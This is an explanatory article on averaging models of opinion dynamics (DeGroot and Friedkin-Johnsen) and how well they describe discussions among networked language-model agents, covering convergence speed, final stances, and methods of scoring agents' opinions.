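# Opinion averaging in groups of language-model agents, and how small a change flips their shared stance

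## How do the averaging models of opinion work?

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how views in a group change as its members hear one another. Its simplest models represent each opinion as a number and each exchange as an averaging of those numbers. Psychologists, statisticians and sociologists built these models for people between the 1950s and the 1990s, and control engineers later arrived at the same equations while trying to coordinate robots and vehicles. Researchers have recently tried the models on groups of language-model agents. Each agent is one language model with its own prompt, which reads messages from other agents and writes its own each round. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, list settings where such groups matter: simulations of human debate, influence operations, and social platforms on which every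 account is a language model. If averaging describes these groups, a small table of weights is enough to work out where a discussion will end, roughly how many rounds it will take, and how much influence would change the outcome.

In a typical discussion, from *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) put 20 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a network that fixes who reads whom. An opening prompt makes each agent for, neutral or against a topic such as Bitcoin, veganism or remote work. In each of 80 rounds, every agent receives its own last response and those of its neighbours, then writes a new one. The prompt also tells a "self-confident" agent to put 80% of the weight on its own previous view and an "open-minded" agent to put 60%, with the remainder split equally among its neighbours. A separate language model then scores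 every response on a scale from against to for.

Prompts differ in how much averaging they ask for. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five agents discuss what kind of person "Noah" is, a topic they chose because a model should know nothing about it. The prompt for each new round begins "Combine others' messages with your previous opinions," which is close to an instruction to average. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) only ask an agent to reconsider its answer after reading one neighbour's, so averaging in their transcripts would be better evidence of how the models behave when they aren't told to average.

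### Repeated averaging

Write x_i(t) for the opinion of agent i after round t, a number between 0 (against) and 1 (for), and x(t) for the whole list of opinions. The number stands for the position an agent states; nothing in the mathematics requires that the agent believe anything. The influence matrix W has one row and one column per agent. Its entry in row i, column j says how much agent i weighs agent j. No entry is negative and every row sums to one. The DeGroot rule is then

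x(t+1) = W x(t)

or, for a single agent, x_i(t+1) = w_i1 x_1(t) + w_i2 x_2(t) + … + w_in x_n(t). The same W applies in every round.

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the averaging rule in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974) for a panel of experts, each of whom has a probability distribution for some unknown quantity. As Abramson explains in *Some Selected Consensus Approaches*, a review from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, each expert repeatedly replaces their distribution with a weighted average of everyone's. After n revisions, the panel's distributions are Wⁿ times the original ones, where W is the matrix of weights. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) traces a special case to the psychologist John French in 1956, whose agents gave equal weight to themselves and to everyone they could hear. French was less interested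 in agreement than in power, meaning how much each member contributes to the group's final opinion.

In an example with three agents in a line, agents 1 and 3 each give half their weight to their own opinion and half to agent 2's. Agent 2 gives half its weight to its own opinion and a quarter to each neighbour's. The rows of W are (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). The agents start with opinions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3.

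| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Range of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.55 | 0.475 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.5875 | 0.55 | 0.5125 | 0.075 |
| Limit | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

The group agrees on 0.55, but not every W leads to agreement. *The DeGroot Learning Model* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives an example in which agent 1 averages the other two agents' opinions and both of them copy agent 1. Starting from opinions (1, 0, 0), the group alternates forever between (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0). A group also fails to agree if it splits into parts that never hear each other. Neither problem occurs if a chain of influence runs from every agent to every other and at least one agent gives some weight to its own last opinion. Language-model agents plausibly do give it weight when their prompts contain their own last messages, so endless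 cycling is not much of a concern for these groups.

These conditions are sufficient but stronger than necessary. The exact requirement, given by Proskurnikov and Tempo, is that the network contain only one closed subgroup (a set of agents who all influence one another and take no influence from outside) and that this subgroup not cycle. A committed agent, one that repeats the same position whatever it reads, is a closed subgroup of one. If a group has only one committed agent and its influence reaches everybody, the group ends at that agent's position. If two committed agents disagree, the group cannot reach agreement.

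When the group does agree, the final value is a weighted average of the first opinions:

final opinion = π_1 x_1(0) + π_2 x_2(0) + … + π_n x_n(0)

The network weights π sum to one and satisfy πW = π. For the three agents, the first column of that equation gives π_1 = 0.5 π_1 + 0.25 π_2, so agent 2 has twice the weight of agent 1 and, by symmetry, twice the weight of agent 3. Hence π = (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), and the group settles at 0.225 + 0.25 + 0.075 = 0.55. The weights depend only on W, so one can compute them before any agent speaks, which makes the final value a prediction rather than a fit. Changing a single row of W can change the weights. If agent 2 followed French's rule and gave each of the three agents a weight of one third, π would be (2/7, 3/7, 2/7) and the group would settle at about 0.557.

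The speed of agreement comes from the eigenvalues of W, the factors by which W stretches or shrinks certain patterns of opinion. The largest is always 1 and belongs to the pattern in which everyone agrees, which averaging leaves alone. The second eigenvalue, the next largest in absolute value, belongs to the most persistent pattern of disagreement. In the example it is 0.5, and the pattern is agent 1 above the group by some amount with agent 3 below by the same amount. Each round halves it, as the last column of the table shows. In general the half-life of disagreement, in rounds, is

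ln 2 / (−ln |second eigenvalue|)

which gives 1 round at 0.5, about 6.6 rounds at 0.9 and about 69 at 0.99. If every agent uses the same row of weights, the second eigenvalue is 0 and one round suffices. In larger groups the formula describes later rounds better than early ones, because several faster-fading patterns overlap at the start. Whether language-model groups keep to this schedule, and whether they end where π says they should, are separate empirical matters.

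Papers in this area use "λ2" (lambda 2) for two different quantities. Yazici and colleagues use it for the second eigenvalue of the weight matrix, as above, where a *smaller* value means faster agreement. (Their matrix is also the transpose of W, with columns that sum to one.) *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in networked control, and *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026) use it for the algebraic connectivity, the second-*smallest* eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, where a *larger* value means faster agreement. The Laplacian has the total weight each agent gives to others on its diagonal, and minus the individual weights elsewhere. For a W whose rows sum to one, it is I − W, where I is the identity matrix. In the three-agent example, both quantities equal 0.5. If every agent instead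 averages its new opinion half and half with its old one, the second eigenvalue rises to 0.75 and the algebraic connectivity falls to 0.25.

### Attachment to the first opinion

DeGroot groups agree under very mild conditions, and human groups often don't. The psychologist Robert Abelson complained about this in 1964, asking "what on earth one must assume" to get a lasting split out of such models. Committed agents are one answer. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen supplied a gentler one. In the model that Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, set out, whatever shaped an agent's opinion before the discussion goes on acting during it. Each round mixes the average of what the agent reads with a constant share of its own first opinion:

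x(t+1) = s W x(t) + (1 − s) x(0)

Here s is the weight on social averaging, between 0 and 1. Setting s = 1 gives the DeGroot rule. He and colleagues copy the mechanism by keeping each agent's first message in the prompt throughout their Friedkin-Johnsen condition but not their DeGroot condition.

To find where the group comes to rest, set x(t+1) and x(t) to the same list x* and solve:

x* = (1 − s)(I − sW)⁻¹ x(0)

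The inverse is shorthand for the sum (1 − s)(I + sW + s²W² + …). The W² term is influence that reaches an agent in two steps, from a neighbour's neighbour, and the W³ term is influence that reaches it in three. A first opinion therefore reaches another agent along every possible chain, and each extra step multiplies its influence by s, so longer chains count for less. Friedkin and Johnsen call the resulting table V. Each row sums to one and gives the weight of each first opinion in the group in one agent's final opinion.

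In the three-agent example with s = 0.8, the opinions settle at 0.66, 0.54 and 0.46. Agent 1's row of V is (7/15, 6/15, 2/15), so its initial opinion makes up nearly half of its final opinion, even though the initial opinion has a weight of only 0.2 in each round. The range shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2 and stays there. With s = 0.5 the final range would be 0.4, and with s = 0.95 it would be about 0.06. As s approaches 1, the disagreement vanishes and V approaches the DeGroot limit, as Friedkin and Johnsen prove in an appendix.

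Disagreement usually survives. If every agent came to rest at the same value c, averaging their opinions would give c, so the rule for agent i would read c = s c + (1 − s) x_i(0), which forces x_i(0) = c. When all agents share the same s, full agreement at the end therefore requires full agreement at the start. This need not hold in the more general version, where each agent has its own s. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that such a group settles on one set of final opinions, whatever opinions it expresses at the start, exactly when every agent either has some attachment to a fixed starting view or is influenced, directly or indirectly, by an agent that does. If only one agent has such an attachment and its influence reaches everyone, the whole group ends at that agent's starting view.

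Friedkin and Johnsen were interested in a dispute in sociology between theories of conformity and conflict. They argued that one mechanism produces both conformity and conflict, depending on how spread out the first opinions are and how strong the influence is. Their model also has the better record with people. Proskurnikov and Tempo cite experiments that support it in small and medium-sized groups.

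### A pull toward the model's own view

Both classical models take everything they know about an agent from its first opinion and its neighbours. A language model brings something else. Training may leave it inclined toward one side of a topic, and a prompt that assigns it the other side does not necessarily remove the inclination. Probine and colleagues therefore add a third term, a constant pull toward a position b that the model favours whatever it was assigned or told. The full rule is

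x(t+1) = s W x(t) + a x(0) + p b, with s + a + p = 1

This model reduces to DeGroot when a = p = 0 and to Friedkin-Johnsen when only p = 0. The symbols vary a good deal between papers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Friedkin and Johnsen | Proskurnikov and Tempo | Probine and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | weight on averaged current opinions | α | λ_i, one per agent | λ_avg |
| a | pull to the agent's own first opinion | β | 1 − λ_i | λ_0 |
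| p | pull to the model's own view | none | none | λ_b |
| b | the position the model favours | none | none | b |

None of the lambdas in the table is an eigenvalue. Probine and colleagues measure opinions on a scale from −1 to 1, which changes the value of b but not the weights. Pokharel and Dantu let b differ from agent to agent.

The resting point is a weighted average of the position b and the Friedkin-Johnsen resting point for the same s, with weights in the ratio p to a. With s = 0.8, a = p = 0.1 and b = 0.95, the three agents settle halfway between (0.66, 0.54, 0.46) and 0.95, at about 0.81, 0.75 and 0.71. If a = 0, the first opinions have no effect on where the group ends, and it reaches b however small p is, though a smaller p makes it take longer.

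With a = 0, p = 0.2 and b = 0.95, disagreement is multiplied by 0.4 each round (s times the second eigenvalue), while the distance between the group's weighted mean and b is multiplied by only 0.8. After five rounds the range of opinions is below 0.01 and the transcript would look like a finished discussion, but the mean is at 0.82, with a third of the distance to b still to go. So a group can resolve its disagreements at roughly the rate W predicts and still settle on a different opinion from the one π predicts.

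The two pulls are easy to confuse when fitting data. If the agents' first opinions all equal b, then a x(0) and p b are both multiples of b and cannot be separated using any transcript. To separate them, an experiment has to assign agents positions that the model does not favour.

### What a transcript can refute

An average of several numbers cannot lie above the largest or below the smallest, so under DeGroot averaging the highest opinion in the group never rises from one round to the next and the lowest never falls. Friedkin-Johnsen averaging also mixes in first opinions. These lie within the starting range, so later opinions stay within it too, but the gap between them can widen again after narrowing. For example, if two agents have first opinions of 0 and 1, each reads only the other, and s = 0.5, they are both at 0.5 after one round, then at 0.25 and 0.75 after two. When an opinion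 is a list of numbers, such as probabilities for several possible diagnoses, opinions stay within the convex hull of the first opinions, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all.

Both classical models can therefore be tested without knowing W. A single opinion outside the starting range, by more than scoring error could explain, rules out both, and Pokharel and Dantu report such opinions. Weights that shift during the discussion would not explain them either. In *Stability and Robustness of Time-Varying Opinion Dynamics*, Abedinzadeh and Akyol (2025) let both the weights and the attachments change every round and still find that long-run opinions stay inside the hull of the agents' fixed innate opinions. An own-view pull does explain opinions outside the range if b lies outside it. The test cannot rule out the classical models when the agents start at both extremes,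 because the starting range then covers every possible opinion.

DeGroot averaging also conserves the group's weighted mean, the average of opinions with π as the weights, because πx(t+1) = πWx(t) = πx(t). In the three-agent example, the weighted mean is 0.55 in every round, although the plain mean falls from 0.567 to 0.55 in the first round. Friedkin-Johnsen averaging also conserves the weighted mean if all agents share the same s. Checking whether the weighted mean stays constant can reveal an own-view pull that checking the range misses. In the example with a = p = 0.1, every agent stays between 0.3 and 0.9, but the weighted mean rises from 0.55 to 0.75. Computing the weighted mean requires π, and therefore W. Wolitzky notes an exception: if the columns of W sum to one as well as the rows, every agent has equal influence, and the plain mean can be used instead.

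The remaining property is that the weights do not depend on what the agents say. Agent 1 in the example gives agent 2 a weight of 0.5, so raising agent 2's opinion by 0.1 raises agent 1's next opinion by 0.05, however far apart their opinions were and however well agent 2 argued. The most familiar exception is homophily, where agents give more weight to those with similar opinions. Probine and colleagues model it by multiplying each weight by exp(−γ × the distance between the two opinions) and rescaling the row to sum to one. With γ = 2 and opinions of 0.9 and 0.5, agent 1's weight on agent 2 drops from 0.5 to 0.31. Each update is still an average, so the range property still holds, but the weighted mean is no longer guaranteed to stay constant.

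An early experiment with people gives reason to doubt fixed weights. Abramson describes the experiment, by Herbert Moskowitz and Steve Bajgier, in which panels and groups using the Delphi method of structured feedback repeatedly estimated quantities such as the percentage of Purdue students on academic probation. DeGroot's model with constant weights did not appear to predict either kind of group. The weights changed, though they tended to settle after several rounds, and members who stated narrower distributions had more weight. Models that based a member's weight on how narrow their distribution was predicted the groups considerably better.

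## How is an agent's written position turned into a number?

The averaging models need a number between 0 and 1 for each agent in each round, but language models write text. Researchers get the number by having a second model grade each message, by looking at the probabilities of possible answers, by comparing the message with reference texts, or by asking the agent. All of these methods make errors, some of which look like the effects the averaging models are meant to detect.

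### From text to number

Yazici and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-5-nano grade every response with a whole number from −3 (against) to 3 (for), then rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1. This gives seven possible opinions, one sixth apart. To reduce noise, they took each agent's average over the last ten rounds as its final opinion. In their Bitcoin discussions, the standard deviation of opinions fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1 and stayed there. Some of this remaining spread may come from the coarse grading scale rather than from disagreement. If half the messages in a group get one grade and half get the next one up, the standard deviation is 0.083, however similar the messages are.

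Graders miss by one step fairly often. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) checked a seven-label grader, Google's Gemma-2-9B, against 1,473 texts that one team member had labelled by hand. The grader's label matched the hand label for 61.8% of the texts and was within one step for 92.5%. Its mistakes were mostly toward the extremes. It also leaned toward "against" by 0.11 on texts about abortion and by 0.13 on texts written by a Qwen model, on a scale from −1 to 1. Averaging over rounds or agents reduces random errors, but not a consistent lean like this one.

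Answer probabilities give a much finer number. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, asked models how confident they were that a claim was true, as a two-digit percentage. Before writing an answer, a model assigns a probability to every possible digit, and the opinion is the expected value of the answer:

x = (1/99) × Σ (10 d₁ + d₂) × p(d₁) × p(d₂ | d₁)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the first and second digits, and the sum runs over all hundred answers from 00 to 99. A model that gives "70" a probability of 0.6 and "80" a probability of 0.4 has an opinion of 74/99, or about 0.75. Repeated measurements agree to within 0.005. However, the expected value can be a number the model would almost never write. For example, an even split between "10" and "90" gives about 0.5. The correlation between the expected value and the number the model wrote was 0.90 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.87 for Mistral-7B.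 The calculation also ignores everything except digits, so it produces a number even when the model is more likely to refuse or explain itself. Companies often don't release full token probabilities for their closed models, so the method can't be used on many of the strongest ones.

Probine and colleagues measured opinion using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They scored each post by its embedding's similarity to that of a "for" text minus its similarity to that of an "against" text. The "against" text can be the "for" text with "It is not true that" in front. For 100 climate posts, the scores correlated moderately with ratings by members of the team. They identified strong agreement well but were noisier for sceptical posts. Rewording the reference texts mostly stretched or shrank the scale, though for Qwen agents discussing vaccines, scores from different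 wordings agreed less well.

Stretching the scale is harmless for most purposes because it changes b but not the weights. Gaps in the record matter more. In this experiment, an agent that had not yet posted got its number from its opening prompt, and an agent that skipped a time step kept its old number. Carrying numbers forward makes agents look more attached to their last opinion than they are. If the embedding model represents prompts differently from posts, an agent's first post will also look like a change of mind. Probine and colleagues warn that their fitted own-view pull may include measurement effects.

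The simplest method is to ask the agent for a number. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) asked every agent for a rating from 0 to 100 in every round. The ratings correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the beliefs the agents were meant to hold. This was a favourable case, because a program stored each belief as a number and described it to the model in words. Most agents' opinions exist only in their messages, so there is no stored number to check a rating against.

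### Distortion between writer and reader

Akbar and colleagues store each of their 20 agents' beliefs as a number. When an agent speaks, the program converts its belief into one of nine phrases, from complete opposition to complete commitment, and a language model writes a sentence or two expressing it. In a separate call, the model reads the comment and estimates, from 0 to 1, how strongly it supports one side. Every listener's belief then moves toward that estimate by a fixed formula. The agents discussed whether a fictional town should expand its railway or keep its roads, a topic the team chose so that the models would not lean strongly toward either side beforehand.

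The speaker's belief and the listeners' estimate of it correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for all four models. The remaining errors were systematic and differed by model. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini exaggerated moderate positions on both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated only positions on the roads side, so listeners estimated a belief of 0.35 as 0.24. Llama 4 Scout shifted every position toward roads.

When agents had almost no attachment to their first opinions, these errors determined the outcome. The average belief at the start was 0.50, and all the groups converged. GPT-5.4 agents settled at 0.50, GPT-5.4 mini agents at 0.44, Claude agents at 0.15 and Llama agents at 0.01.

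Suppose agents take every opinion, including their own last one, to be 0.02 lower than it is. Under DeGroot averaging, the group's weighted mean falls by 0.02 per round, so a group that starts at 0.5 reaches zero in 25 rounds. Under Friedkin-Johnsen averaging, the total fall levels off at 0.02 × s/(1 − s), which is 0.08 when s = 0.8. Attachment to first opinions did protect the groups in the experiment. When Akbar and colleagues made some agents stubborn, final beliefs came close to the Friedkin-Johnsen prediction for all four models (R² of 0.93 to 0.99).

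Exaggeration on both sides cancels out only while a group is balanced. A group of GPT agents that leaned slightly to one side would probably have drifted further that way. This drift matters for any group near the threshold between two stances.

The team had already corrected the readers for overconfidence, using 100 comments that a person had labelled. The correction divides the log-odds of each estimate by a constant. With a constant of 2, for example, 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.1 becomes 0.25. The correction treats both sides alike, so it can't remove an error that favours one side.

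One-sided distortion is also hard to tell apart from an own-view pull. If reading moves every opinion 10% of the way toward some position b, DeGroot averaging becomes

x(t+1) = 0.9 W x(t) + 0.1 b

which is exactly the own-view model with p = 0.1. A fitted p could therefore reflect what a model favours on the topic, or how it writes and reads about any topic. Akbar and colleagues attribute their drift to writing and reading because the town is fictional. That is plausible, but they tested only one question, and rail was always the "for" side. Llama may understate support in general, or it may just lean toward roads.

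An outside grader's errors are less serious in this respect because the agents never see the grades. Mistakes distort the record of the discussion but don't affect the discussion itself.

### Runs without peers

An agent's position can also drift without social influence. To measure this drift, researchers run a control with the same agent and starting point but no messages from peers.

Fadel and colleagues ran groups of 25 agents, each with a role such as nurse or shop owner, for ten rounds on abortion, climate policy, immigration or the political direction of a country. They used three small open models and three random seeds, which made 36 combinations of model, topic and seed. Each combination had one solo run, in which agents saw only their own last message, and three group runs on different networks. All four runs shared the same first round.

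The solo agents, who read no other agent's writing, lost 44% of their variance in opinion on average, from 0.573 to 0.324. The groups lost 86% on a fully connected network, 82% on a network of two loosely linked blocks and 70% on a "small-world" network, where most links are local. Of the 108 groups, 98 ended with less variance than their solo counterparts. On average, the solo agents' variance fell by a little over half as much as the groups' did. But the solo agents became more moderate, while the groups became more extreme.

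In the solo runs, almost all of the drop in variance came between rounds 1 and 2. Only the first-round prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned position, so part of the drop may come from removing that instruction. This doesn't undermine the comparison between solo and group runs, because both used the same prompts. When the agents' own labels replaced the grader's, 98 of 108 groups still ended with lower variance than their solo runs. The difference between the fully connected and small-world networks was statistically significant only with the grader's labels.

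*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to individual changes of answer. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again in three separate conditions, starting from the same first answer each time: with no peer information, with its peers' answers, and with its peers' answers and reasoning. The team sorted the resulting 5,200 cases, one per copy per question, as follows.

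| What the agent did | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer with no peers | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Held firm alone, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing only answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Held firm in both of those conditions, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Showed some other pattern of change | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

The team calls the second row "strict conformity". It makes up 29.3% of the 3,277 cases in which the agent kept its answer when it saw no peers' answers. After reading their peers' answers, 46.9% of agents changed their own. More than half of those agents also changed without seeing any peers' answers, though not always to the same answer. Without the control, one might have attributed all of the changes to peer pressure.

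These rates depend heavily on the setting. Copies of one model tend to disagree on questions where the model is unsure, so 37% is probably high for questions in general. On all 198 questions of the GPQA-Diamond science benchmark, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers without peers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% after seeing its peers' answers, perhaps because they made it more likely to keep its own. Subtracting the rate without peers from the rate with them would therefore give a negative estimate of social influence.

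Chance changes also make the categories less reliable. Across three identical first calls on the same GPQA-Diamond question, 22.4% of answer pairs differed. An agent can therefore keep its answer in the control, switch to a peer's answer by chance in the peer condition, and be counted as a conformist. Repeating the control several times per agent would show how often this happens.

The control prompt's wording can also affect the result. Dhayalkar found that 41.4% of Llama-3.1-8B's updates fell outside the range of the two opinions it had seen, but only 3.7% did after correcting for the drift that occurs without peers. The control prompt asked the model to "reconsider", whereas the peer prompts did not. That word nearly doubled GPT-4o's changes in the GPQA-Diamond test, so the correction may be too large.

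### Testing averaging with imperfect numbers

Coarse grades can hide a linear process. If we round the opinions of the three agents in a line from the DeGroot example to the nearest sixth, the recorded range of opinions goes 0.5, 0.33, 0.17, 0.17, 0. The discussion seems to stall and then end abruptly, although the true range halves each round. The recorded weighted mean varies between 0.50 and 0.54, while the true one stays at 0.55.

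The range test is more reliable. Rounding and order-preserving exaggeration never reverse the order of two opinions, so they can't push one outside the starting range, though rounding can hide a small move outside it. Random errors can make an opinion falsely appear to leave the range. A discussion with 20 agents and 80 rounds produces 1,600 grades, so a few that lie one step outside the range don't prove that any opinion left it.

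A scale with ends can also hide differences in strength among agents at the same extreme. In Fadel and colleagues' experiment, 21 groups ended with no recorded disagreement, and every agent in them had the most extreme label. Expected values err in the opposite direction near the ends, because any uncertainty pulls the number inward. If a model gives "99" a probability of 0.95 and spreads the rest evenly over all the answers, its expected value is 0.975 instead of 1.

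Random errors in the grades also bias the fitted weights. When a grade is too high by chance, the agent's next grade tends to be lower, so the agent seems to have moved back toward the others. The fit then puts too little weight on the agent's last opinion and too much on its neighbours, its first opinion or a fixed position b. The bias grows as a group converges, because the true differences shrink while the errors don't. The group's average is more reliable, because independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 leave an error of about 0.02 in the mean of 30 agents.

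| Measure | Smallest step on a 0–1 scale | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-label grading | 0.17 | Large movements and clear stances | Small shifts, or differences among extreme opinions |
| Expected value of the answer | under 0.01 | Small changes in a single update | The effect of arguments, if peers' messages contain only numbers |
| Embedding similarity | no fixed step | Movement over time on one topic | Where neutral lies |
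| Agent's own 0–100 rating | 0.01 | Whether another measure is roughly right | What position readers take from the message |

Where the scale places neutral matters most for flips, because a group's stance depends on whether its average is above or below 0.5. On a seven-label scale, every opinion from about 0.42 to 0.58 is labeled "neutral", so the group's average could cross 0.5 without any agent's label changing.

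## Does plain averaging predict how fast agents agree and where they end?

DeGroot averaging uses the second eigenvalue of W to predict how fast agents agree, and the network weights π to predict their final opinion. When Yazici and colleagues tested both predictions against their Gemini discussions, DeGroot averaging predicted the speed well but the final opinion little better than guessing.

### Twenty agents on random networks

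Their public dataset contains 764 discussions and more than 1.2 million responses. The main experiment had 315 discussions, each with 20 agents and 80 rounds. The team randomly chose the topic from eight (Bitcoin, euthanasia, veganism, vaping, gene editing, ghosting, Cristiano Ronaldo and remote work), as well as each agent's opening stance and character. Most of the networks were also random, meaning that every possible link had the same chance of existing, usually between 15% and 35%. A random network of 20 agents tends to split into separate pieces if that chance is below about 15%. A few discussions used a ring or a network in which everyone reads everyone.

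In theory, how fast agents agree depends heavily on the network. If 20 agents each put 60% of the weight on their own last opinion and everyone reads everyone, the second eigenvalue is 0.58 and disagreement halves every 1.3 rounds. If each agent instead reads only its two neighbours in a ring, the second eigenvalue is 0.98 and disagreement takes 35 rounds to halve.

The Gemini groups behaved much as this theory suggests. Across 50 Bitcoin discussions, an exponential curve fitted the average fall in disagreement with an R² of 0.965. Groups with more links agreed faster and ended closer together. To test the eigenvalue formula, Yazici and colleagues ran 113 more discussions in which the self-confident agents' stated weight on their own opinion varied from 65% to 90%. They counted the rounds until the standard deviation of opinions halved. The average halving times were close to the half-lives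 the formula gives.

The final opinions did not follow π. Predicted and actual opinions typically differed by 0.32 (root mean squared error) on a scale from 0 to 1. When the team sorted final opinions into against, neutral and for, the predictions were right 32% of the time, about the same as random guessing (33%). With only for and against, they were right 60% of the time.

These scores are a weaker test of averaging than they look. The opening stances were an even random mix, so the predicted final opinion was nearly always close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 between groups. Predicting 0.5 for every group would probably have given about the same error. The scores therefore show that groups moved away from the middle, but they are weaker evidence on whether the first opinions mattered. The team treats 60% as no real improvement on chance, but if each of the 315 discussions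 counts once, coin flips would reach 60% less than once in a thousand tries, so the first opinions may have kept a little influence.

Another 150 discussions started with a large majority on one side of Bitcoin or veganism, to test the effect of the first opinions more directly. Under DeGroot averaging, a group that starts mostly "for" should normally end "for". Bitcoin groups that started "against" tended to stay there, but groups that started "for" could still end up "against". Veganism groups leaned toward "for" instead. No single set of network weights explains this difference, because π does not depend on the topic.

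### How the speed can be right and the end point wrong

The two results are compatible if something moves all the agents in the same direction. Suppose every agent has the same own-view pull p toward the same position b, and no attachment to its first opinion. The rule is then x(t+1) = s W x(t) + p b, with s + p = 1. Let m(t) = πx(t) be the group's weighted mean, and let d(t) be the list of the agents' differences from that mean, d_i(t) = x_i(t) − m(t).

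Multiplying the rule by π, and using πW = π, gives the movement of the mean:

m(t+1) = s m(t) + p b

Subtracting this from each agent's new opinion gives the movement of the disagreement:

d(t+1) = s W d(t)

The position b appears in the first equation but not in the second. The pull therefore moves the whole group away from the opinion that π predicts, but it barely changes the half-life when p is small.

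Even a very small pull is enough over 80 rounds. The table shows its effects on a group whose second eigenvalue is 0.9.

| Own-view pull p | Half-life of disagreement, in rounds | Share of the distance to b covered in 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 6.0 | 55% |
| 0.02 | 5.5 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 4.4 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | over 99% |

If b is 0, a pull of only about 0.013 can move a group from 0.5 to 0.18, an error of 0.32. It would shorten the half-life from 6.6 rounds to 5.9. This change would be hard to see in Yazici and colleagues' plot of halving times, which spreads 110 discussions over 30 bins, an average of fewer than four per bin. A pull of 0.1 would be much easier to see because it would cut the half-life in half. Other experiments are needed to measure the pull and find its source.

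The explanation assumes that all agents have the same pull, b. If b varied between agents, the second equation would gain a term for those differences, and disagreement would level off above zero. Twenty copies of one model plausibly lean the same way, but a group that mixes models with opposite leanings might never agree, even on a network where averaging predicts quick agreement.

The split also implies that, on the same network and with the same p, groups discussing Bitcoin and groups discussing veganism should lose their disagreement at the same rate, even though their averages move in opposite directions. Yazici and colleagues don't break their halving times down by topic, but anyone could check this with their dataset.

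### Weights written into the prompt

The agreement on speed may simply reflect instruction-following. The team built W from the same self-weights that it wrote into the prompts, and in the half-life experiment it varied the eigenvalue partly by changing those weights. If a prompt tells Gemini to keep 90% of its opinion and Gemini then changes slowly, this is evidence that it follows instructions, but much weaker evidence that language models average opinions without such instructions.

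Yazici and colleagues ran 108 discussions in which the prompts described agents as self-confident or open-minded but didn't state the weights. The average final standard deviation was 0.165, compared with 0.083 when the prompts stated the weights, and they put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at about 2 in 10²⁰. So stating the weights brought the agents closer to agreement, but it may not have made them agree faster, since a group can settle quickly at a higher level of disagreement. The reported half-life match covers only discussions with stated weights. Without them, nobody can calculate the second eigenvalue in advance, because W is unknown.

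Instruction-following explains the effect of the network less completely. The prompts printed in the paper give a total weight for "others' opinions" but do not say how to divide it among neighbours. Gemini had to combine several messages without a weight for each, and may have weighted them unequally, but groups with more links still agreed faster. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), which derives exponential agreement for star-shaped and fully connected networks, warns that fixed weights leave out the effects of verbosity, persuasive wording and rhetorical dominance.

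The comparison with the formula is also slightly imprecise. Simulated DeGroot agents would often halve their disagreement sooner than the formula suggests, because their starting disagreement includes the faster-fading patterns. A stricter test would run the averaging rule on each network from the same first opinions and compare its halving time with Gemini's.

### Does the network still matter without stated weights?

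In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) had seven agents judge whether 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes were true, and counted the rounds until all seven agreed. Agents with more neighbours agreed faster, even when they read their neighbours' responses without numerical weights or confidence scores. In that condition, going from two neighbours to six cut the average time from 6.9 rounds to 5.0 for GPT-4o, from 7.4 to 5.4 for GPT-3.5 and from 6.7 to 5.1 for Llama 3.3.

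The effect was much smaller than simple averaging would predict. If every agent weighed itself and each neighbour equally, the second eigenvalue would be 0.75 with two neighbours and 0 with six, so groups with six neighbours per agent would agree after one round, but they took about five. That figure may be too low, because discussions stopped after ten rounds and the time to agreement is undefined for groups that had not agreed by then.

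Han and colleagues also varied a "self-weight", and their results seem to contradict averaging. On the fully connected network, GPT-4o groups took 5.8 rounds to agree with a self-weight of 0 and 2.9 with a self-weight of 1. Under DeGroot averaging, agents with a self-weight of 1 would never change their minds. Han and colleagues write that lowering the self-weight can speed up agreement, which is the opposite of what they measured. The results probably differ from DeGroot averaging because agents read their neighbours' answers and gave a new answer *before* a program applied the weight. A self-weight of 1 therefore preserved an answer that social influence had already changed. W contains the weight on an agent's previous opinion, so these runs don't test its predictions about self-weight.

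### Measured rates of agreement

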